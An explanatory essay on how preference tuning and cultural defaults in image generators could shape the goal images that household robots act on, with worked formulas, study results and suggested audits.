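Asking for "a perfect dinner table" pushes a goal toward pictures that people call perfect. Preference tuning gives many generators a similar push during training, which affects their outputs whatever the prompt. Developers show people several outputs, train a reward model to predict which ones they prefer, and then train the generator to make outputs that score highly. The raters usually judge how a picture looks, not what it would be like to live in the room it shows.

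### From choices to probabilities

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first output:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_1)-r(x_2))}}.$$

If layout B scores one point more than layout A, raters choose B in about 73% of comparisons.

The developer wants a high average reward without moving too far from the original generator, p_ref. The usual objective is to maximize E_q[r(x)] − λ KL(q ‖ p_ref), and its solution is

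$$q(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\lambda\big).$$

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the original distribution. A smaller λ makes the tilt stronger. Suppose B scores one point more than both A and C.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 40% | 7% |
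| 0.5 | 31% | 65% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 93% | 1% |

At λ = 0.25, the generator almost never produces layout A, although raters still chose it over B 27% of the time. B would also get the same reward whether every rater chose it 73% of the time or 73% of raters always chose it, so a mild preference that everyone shares can score the same as a strong one that divides people. Real tuning only approximates the formula, because developers stop training after a limited number of steps and some leave out the KL term.

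### Who rates, and what they judge

Four public datasets of ratings, three from 2023 and one from 2025, have shaped many of the reward models in use.

| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web application | Which image they personally preferred | 584,000 |
| ImageRewardDB | Contract workers | Match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness | 137,000 |
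| HPD v2 | 57 contract workers | Match with the text, image quality and aesthetic appeal | 798,000 |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 screened annotators for most pairs | Aesthetics, match with the text and coherence | 1.17 million |

The reward models PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2 and HPSv3 were trained on these datasets, respectively. None of the instructions told raters to consider whether anyone could use the room in the picture.

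*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that its raters had no special training in art and that only seven were 35 or older. Raters agreed 92% of the time when comparing DALL-E 2 with a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. As generators improve, ratings may therefore depend more on the raters' taste.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) screened for agreement. Annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and they trained HPSv3 only on annotated pairs with a confidence above 95%. This screening gives a clearer signal, but Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that it discards the disagreements in which unusual tastes would appear.

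### How generators use the ratings

Diffusion-DPO, an early method from 2023, trains a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected images, without a separate reward model. Newer methods mostly use reinforcement learning. In Flow-GRPO (2025), the generator makes a group of images from one prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then makes each image more or less likely according to

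$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Dividing by σ makes small differences count. If every table in the group fits the prompt, a slightly glossier one can still earn a large positive A. DiffusionNFT, also from 2025, keeps the comparison within a group but trains on noisy versions of the finished images instead of on the sampler's steps.

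*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current generator combines several rewards. Annotators scored images from 1 to 5 to train separate reward models for prompt match, aesthetics and, for portraits, facial attractiveness. Another reward, for image editing, measures whether the model made the requested change, which is closer to what a robot needs from a goal image.

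Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of 18 leading open-weight image generators in August 2026. They found preference tuning in ten and none in three, and couldn't tell for the other five. The three without it include BAGEL and FLUX.1 Kontext, the starting points for the goal-image generators in the robot systems π0.7 and SGE-Goal. Goal images in those two systems may therefore reflect the raters' taste less than images from a typical new generator.

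### Less variety and a glossy finish

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 and measured the effects. To measure layout variety, they made several images from each of many prompts, such as one for three boats on a white background. The score was one minus the average overlap in the objects' positions from image to image.

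| Version | HPS v2.1 score | Layout variety | Style variety | Correct objects, counts and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.563 | 0.179 | 0.663 |
| Tuned with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.488 | 0.130 | 0.522 |
| Tuned with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.389 | 0.044 | 0.517 |
| Tuned with D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.636 |

When generators were tuned with the two standard methods, the reward rose while variety and accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues report that HPS v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar correction and applies it during tuning.

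D²-Align shows that tuning doesn't have to reduce variety, although its correction may not be the only reason it kept its variety. It tuned the generator for 20 steps, while the two standard methods used 300. SRPO, which also ran for 20 steps, kept its layout variety too, at 0.580.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found related faults in a newer generator, FLUX.2-dev. After tuning, it sometimes added garbled text nobody requested, in one case on a napkin. It also drifted toward a photographic look when prompted for an illustration.

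### When the prompt asks for something plain

Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models can pick the picture that better fits a prompt when the prompt asks for something raters usually dislike. They had a language model rewrite 300 image captions to request qualities such as poor lighting or negative emotion, then generated one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. The reward model HPSv3 picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt 38% of the time. BLIP, an image-and-text model without preference tuning, was correct 97% of the time, so the task wasn't too hard. PickScore reached 85%, which shows that the problem varies a lot between reward models.

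A more controlled test used pictures of happy people edited to show anger, fear or sadness, with as little else changed as possible. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness.

Generators can pick up the same bias. With a version of FLUX tuned on HPS v2.1 and a prompt-matching score, the rewritten prompt produced a better match than the original caption in only about 36% of cases. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore did not do significantly worse than its base model.

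Mannering and colleagues traced one such bias to the raters. They had 47 people rank images of faces, including real photographs. Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions mentioned only image quality, and the tendency was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference. Participants rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them, so the rankings may have influenced those ratings.

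The researchers then used HPS v2.1 to steer the generator PixArt-α, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. Reward models can also favor particular groups of people. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that HPS and ImageReward generally rank images of White people highest.

### Language models and approved behavior

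Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of language models, each a base model and its tuned version. They used 10,050 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation or coordination. Each model received the game so far and gave probabilities for the person's next choice. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the real choices in 213 of 235 usable comparisons.

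The result reversed when there was no history to consider. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In the single-round games, their predictions were also closer to what game theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model from what people do toward what people approve of, which helps only where the two agree. The tuned versions had typically also learned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

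Ratings can also narrow a model's answers when raters consider all of them equally good. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters favor text that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Zhang's group calls this typicality bias.

To see its effect, suppose raters like layouts A, B and C equally but give each a familiarity bonus of 0.5 ln p_ref(x). The tuned distribution is then

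$$q(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\,1+0.5/\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a 70/20/10 split becomes 91/7/2. Collecting more ratings won't fix this, because the reward model has correctly learned what raters choose.

One remedy for narrow answers is to ask for several answers with a probability for each, then sample from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this Verbalized Sampling. Ratings are only one cause of narrow answers. In some model families, variety falls most during earlier training on example answers, and some tuned models produce answers that are too varied.

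### A room that photographs well

These results suggest how preference tuning could spoil a household goal. Suppose a generator draws a working desk, with a charger, a pill box and a pile of current papers, 80% of the time and an empty desk 20% of the time. If raters prefer the empty desk in 73% of comparisons, tuning at λ = 0.5 raises the empty desk's share to 65%. A robot that takes the empty desk as its goal puts the pills in a drawer, where their owner may forget them. For a living room, the same taste among raters might lead to a goal image in which the chairs face the camera instead of each other.

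This is an inference from pictures, since none of the image-tuning studies above had a robot carry out the goals. Ban and colleagues list the lack of tests in agentic workflows as a limitation. The language-model study measured predictions of people's choices, not an agent's actions.

A different kind of rating has helped real robots. For example, π0.7's training recordings had quality labels, for which people judged how well the robot had done the job rather than how attractive the result looked.

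Loss of accuracy is probably the most serious risk for simple tasks, because adherence to the prompt predicted robot success much better than photorealism did in Chatterjee and colleagues' tests. A tuned generator that draws a beautiful table with the wrong number of forks would probably be less useful than an untuned one that draws a plainer table with the right number.

### Rewarding accuracy and usefulness

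Preference tuning can also make a generator more accurate if the reward includes accuracy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, tuning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's score for matching the prompt from 57.64 to 59.28 out of 100. Its rating on a public site where people vote between images rose by 78 points, and its rating for image editing rose by 93.

Ban and colleagues separated the effects of different rewards on FLUX.2-dev. Their preference reward came from about 5 million votes. For accuracy, they turned each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions on whether the requested content was present. A second checklist covered unwanted additions. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the tuned model to the original.

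| Reward used for tuning | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% |
| Requested content only | 37% |
| Both | 59% |
| Both, with a check for unwanted additions | 64% |

Merging the last version with another trained to avoid known faults raised the figure to 66%. In live user votes, the merged model gained 69 rating points, enough to win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original.

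The check for additions applied only to prompts that required strict adherence, because using it on every prompt removed harmless background detail. A robot's goal image nearly always needs to follow its prompt strictly, since the robot may try to reproduce anything extra.

Developers could also collect ratings of usefulness, for example by asking raters which desk they could start work at tomorrow or which kitchen they could cook in safely. The wording of the question is likely to matter. Mannering and colleagues tested five preference models and found the weakest link between attractiveness and score in ImageReward, whose raters had judged fidelity and the match with the text instead of personal taste. DALL-E-Bot's raters came closer to judging usefulness, since they scored how happy they would be with an arrangement at home, but they too saw only photographs. The owner's opinion after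 a week with the new arrangement would be better evidence.

Some requirements work better as a veto than as another score added to the total. When a check found a known fault in an image, Ban and colleagues canceled any positive preference reward for it. This version beat the original model 63% of the time, compared with 53% for a version that gave images extra reward for avoiding the faults. A designer could apply the same kind of veto to any picture in which the pill box has disappeared.

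### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

A designer who has both the tuned and untuned versions of a generator can measure how tuning changed its goals. As when comparing prompt wordings or guidance strengths, the designer generates at least 100 goals per scene from each version, with everything else unchanged, then compares the mix of outcomes, how closely the goals follow the prompt, and the robot's success rate. Some prompts should ask for plain, dim or cluttered results, to test whether the tuned version still follows them. People who don't know which version made each goal should also judge whether they could use the result.

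General measures of image variety aren't enough for comparing the mix of outcomes. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses two measures that average the visual distance between pairs of images, but a different tablecloth can increase that distance even when the layout is the same. Chen and colleagues' measure of object positions is more suitable, although it doesn't distinguish a fork from a chopstick in the same place.

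The proportions also show what the tuning rewarded, even if the developer hasn't published the reward model. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\lambda}=\ln\frac{q(B)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)}-\ln\frac{q(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}.$$

If the percentages change from 70/20/10 to 31/65/4, the result is about 2, which means tuning made the ratio of B to A about seven times as large. The designer can then look for what B's pictures have in common.

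The two versions should differ only in the tuning, but they don't always. The last training stage of Qwen-Image-2.0-RL also builds guidance into the model, which could by itself narrow the range of goals it generates. The tuned models of Ban and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because each is a small add-on to an unchanged base model, which can be restored by switching off the add-on. If the tuned version is more accurate but less varied, the designer can use the base version to find the range of possible layouts, let the user choose one, and have the tuned version draw it.

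## Whose homes and habits the generated goals depict

The instruction "Set the table for dinner" doesn't mention a country, but any picture of the result has to show a particular way of eating. The generator supplies one from its training data, and people who already eat that way may not notice that the instruction didn't specify it.

### How a place gets into the picture

Captions give some idea of where training pictures come from. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to identify the countries named in English captions from three large collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada made up 48% of the captions that named a location. Africa made up 3.8% and South America 1.8%, though South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions.

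These figures leave out most pictures of home interiors. In one of the collections, 83% of kitchen captions and 85% of living-room captions named no place, and a prompt that names no place resembles those captions. The homes a generator depicts by default may be even less varied than the collection if captions name the country less often for American homes. Suppose 60 of 100 kitchen pictures are American, and captions name the country for 10% of those and half of the other 40. American kitchens then make up 54 of the 74 unlabeled pictures, or 73%.

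Kitchens and bedrooms were also the least varied of the 20 subjects in the study. The effective number of different pictures within a country averaged 4.6 for both, compared with 9.2 for all subjects.

Later steps can narrow the range further. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) distinguishes gaps in a model's training data from the model's tendency to overproduce the most common patterns in that data. Strong guidance and preference tuning can both cause this overproduction in image generators. A filter that keeps only attractive pictures can also remove ordinary homes.

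The prompt itself may change before it reaches the generator. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited the hidden rewriting step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", in English with no place named. They then submitted each prompt for 31 combinations of place and language, and measured how far the rewritten version moved from the rewritten original:

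$$d = 1-\cos\big(E(\text{no place}),\,E(\text{place})\big).$$

E turns a text into a list of numbers. The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, with distances of 0.21 to 0.31, while Finland reached 0.47. Most of the other prompts were in local languages, which could add to the distance. But language doesn't explain all of the difference, because Germany's prompts, in German, were closer to the default than the English prompts for India or Australia.

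When prompts don't specify a culture, image generators often depict Western meals and ceremonies. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) noticed that "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that neutral prompts for weddings, holidays and funerals produced mostly Western settings, and that about 83% of pictures for religious prompts showed Christian symbols or places.

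### Two studies from 2023

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries how well generated pictures matched their surroundings. Each person rated 80 pictures from 1 to 5. The pictures came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and covered ten subjects, including kitchens, dresses and weddings. Half of the prompts named the person's country.

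| Raters' country | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Western defaults alone don't explain India's high score. Scores rose with a country's population but were unrelated to its income per person. However, many poorer countries, such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, were left out because the researchers couldn't recruit enough people there.

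*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures from five generators with photographs that residents of six world regions had taken of 27 kinds of object. It measured realism as the share of generated pictures that resembled real ones from the region, and coverage as the share of real pictures that had a similar generated one. When the prompt named no place, scores were similar across regions. Naming the region lowered both scores for four of the five generators, and Africa and West Asia scored lower than Europe. Generated pictures of stoves in West Asia, for example, showed basins of burning coal or stoves outdoors, which were rare in the region's photographs.

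The two studies' results seem to conflict for prompts that name no place. One likely reason is that many of the objects in *DIG In*, such as bags, look much the same everywhere, unlike houses and weddings. Residents may also notice differences that an automatic comparison misses.

A newer version of one generator scored lower than an older one. Hall and colleagues suspect that extra training on attractive pictures made its images less like real life. They also found that the scores depended on the reference photographs. When they used a collection that deliberately covered poorer homes, naming the region improved the scores for Africa, so a stereotype can look accurate if the reference photographs show it too.

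### What has improved since

In *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), people from ten countries judged generated pictures of greetings, family life, etiquette, religion and important dates. In 44% of ratings, they gave the picture less than full marks for matching the prompt. About half of those failures involved something the prompt only implied, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-Image scored 0.85 and Imagen 3 scored 0.79, while the openly available Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux scored 0.66 and 0.63.

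The best commercial generators are now good at drawing what a prompt states, but they still often draw stereotypes when the prompt leaves something open. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used 1,831 neutral prompts to test four generators for social stereotypes in general, not only geographical ones. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, yet had the highest average stereotype score of the four, 3.49 out of 5. Stable Diffusion 3, an older model, scored 3.22.

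Video generators also miss many cultural details. In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model answer detailed questions about the people, settings and behavior in generated videos of ten countries. Even when the prompts described each scene in detail, the best generator, Wan 2.2, met only 56.8% of the expectations these questions tested. No generator scored above 52.1% on behavior, which includes gestures and is what a robot following a video plan would copy.

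In the same study, removing the country's name from a short prompt lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points for LTX-2 and 4.7 for Veo 3.1 Fast. Without the name, some scores were as much as 36 points lower than with detailed prompts, so most of the benefit came from describing the scene rather than naming the country.

*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which language models were more accurate about Western regions and favored Western perspectives, including in cultural judgments. A written goal can therefore default to a Western perspective, as a picture can, although a person can spot this more easily in a list.

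### Why naming the country is only a partial fix

Naming a country in the prompt often replaces a foreign default with a stereotype. Urman and colleagues found that the prompt-rewriting step added words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" to nearly every prompt about Switzerland or Finland, whatever the subject. To test whether this affected the pictures, they gave the original and rewritten prompts to two generators that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones for the United Kingdom, which the originals generally hadn't. This is good evidence that rewriting causes some of the stereotyping, though the main test covered only four English-speaking countries.

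Clothing shows a similar pattern. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro to generate pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, working at home, drinking coffee, jogging and playing soccer. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of all the pictures and in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. These percentages alone don't prove exaggeration, because the study doesn't measure how people really dress. The impractical clothes in 15.9% of the jogging and soccer pictures are clearer evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer generator, used traditional clothing less often than DALL-E 3 (25.7% against 31.1%) but impractical clothing more often (18.2% against 13.6%).

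Automatic selection could make stereotyping worse. When the prompt named a country, three automatic scorers tended to rate pictures with traditional clothing as better matches. A system that generates several goals and keeps the best match may therefore choose a stereotyped picture even if the generator also produced alternatives.

A country also contains many kinds of home. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measured this variety in 160,000 pictures of ten subjects, including stoves, chairs and plates of food, from 16 countries. For each feature, such as the material of a house, they calculated

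$$D=\frac{e^{H}-1}{k-1},$$

where H is the entropy of the answers and k is the number of possible answers. D is 0 if every picture is the same and 1 if all the answers are equally common. The 70/20/10 mix of table layouts scores 0.61, while the 92/6/2 mix that strong guidance might produce scores only 0.19.

Features of the generated objects averaged 0.44, compared with 0.60 in photographs taken by residents. Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicted 99% of Egyptian houses as stone. The newer models in the comparison all produced less varied objects than the oldest one.

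Many users won't think to name their country in a prompt, because someone in Osaka, for example, thinks of a Japanese kitchen as just a kitchen. Even a user who names their country may belong to a minority or a migrant family with different customs.

### The opposite error

Forcing variety into every picture can also go wrong. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate.

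In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), a language model rewrote prompts to add diversity. Pictures of African houses became more varied, but some prompts for an Ethiopian car produced one painted in the colors of the country's flag. Household goals generated this way could also vary in ways nobody wants. For example, a robot might lay chopsticks in one home and a shared platter in the next, regardless of who lives there.

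### From a biased picture to a rearranged home

A robot given a biased picture of a home as its goal can rearrange a real home to match. *Set It Up* (2025) generated arrangements for dining tables and had a two-armed robot carry them out in three dining scenes. The image and video audits above didn't have robots carry out the goals, so the effects listed in this table are inferences.

| Request | Possible default | Effect in a home with another custom |
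|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | Bare counters | The robot puts away a rice cooker that the family uses at every meal |
| Set the table | Chairs, separate plates and cutlery | It moves a meal from a cloth on the floor to a table |
| Make the bed | Covers spread over a mattress | It leaves out a futon that the family folds away each morning |
| Lay out clothes for work | A suit, or traditional dress if the prompt names a nationality | It puts away what the person really wears |
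| Prepare the room for a funeral | Flowers and rows of chairs | It clears the floor space that mourners need |

Some robot systems reduce the risk by starting from the real room. An edited photograph keeps the family's own kitchen, and DALL-E-Bot's prompt lists only the objects on the table. But if a house has both forks and chopsticks, the generator's default may still determine which ones the robot puts out.

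Errors from a shared generator also affect the same people each time. If random faults spoil 30% of dinners, every household loses about three dinners in ten. If all the robots set the table in layout A and 30% of households want something else, those households get the wrong table every evening and the others never do. The success rate is 70% in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference. Photographs of the robots' tables may later enter training data and make layout A look even more common.

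### Auditing the defaults

A designer can check for this before putting a robot into homes.

1. Write requests as users would, in their own languages and without naming a place.
2. Generate at least 150 goals per request with the complete system, including any prompt rewriting, filtering and guidance.
3. Ask people from the communities served to sort the goals by custom, and to say whether they would accept each one at home.
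4. Survey the users about their own customs and compare the shares.
5. Report the result for each group of users as well as the average.

Rare customs are easy to miss in a small batch of goals. If a custom appears in 2% of goals, a batch of 100 has a 13% chance of not including it, and a batch of 150 has a 5% chance.

Automatic scoring isn't a safe substitute for local judges. In 2023, Basu and colleagues tested whether CLIP could choose the picture that residents found more representative, and its choice matched theirs 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *CultureScore*, 45 residents of nine countries ranked Veo 3.1 Fast first for cultural accuracy, although its automatic score was the lowest of the three generators. Local judges can also explain an error. In *Going PLACES* (2026), testers in Karnataka, India, reported that a prompt for the festival of Onam had produced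 a scene of people mourning a death.

Suppose 45% of surveyed users want layout A, 35% want B and 20% want C, while 92% of the generated goals show A, 6% show B and 2% show C. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.47, and the system badly underrepresents B and C. Matching the users' shares wouldn't solve the problem, because a layout drawn at random would often be wrong for the household that got it. The audit can show which customs are missing, but the robot still has to find out which one each household follows.

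### Learning from the household

Three sources of information could replace the generator's default.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own photographs | Show real objects and positions | May show clutter, and may not cover rare events |
| A few examples of the user's choices | Can extend to new objects | May suggest the wrong rule |
| A question before acting | Can cover rare events and exceptions | Takes the user's time |

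Photographs suit routine arrangements, such as a breakfast table, but the user should choose ones without misplaced objects. They also raise privacy concerns if the system sends them to an outside service.

Examples are more useful when the robot has to place something new. TidyBot did this by turning a person's choices into a written rule. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) tests this approach on a larger scale, with 432 arrangements of household objects by 72 people. Each person arranged the same kind of space six times, so a system can learn from some of that person's arrangements and be tested against the rest.

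Asking is the best choice when a mistake would be offensive or hard to undo, as with a funeral. It can also take little effort. If a household wants layout B, one question on the first evening might prevent nearly all of the 365 wrong tables it could otherwise get in a year. The robot should ask how the household eats, since asking where its members come from would only lead back to a national stereotype. It could also show several layouts, as participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested for ambiguous prompts.

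Current language models seem able to follow a household's rules when told what they are. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of AI models as household robots, reversed rules on matters such as whom to serve first. Models succeeded under the reversed rules in 56 of the 57 cases where they had succeeded under the original ones. The models were given the rules, so the test doesn't show what they would do without them or whether they would ask.
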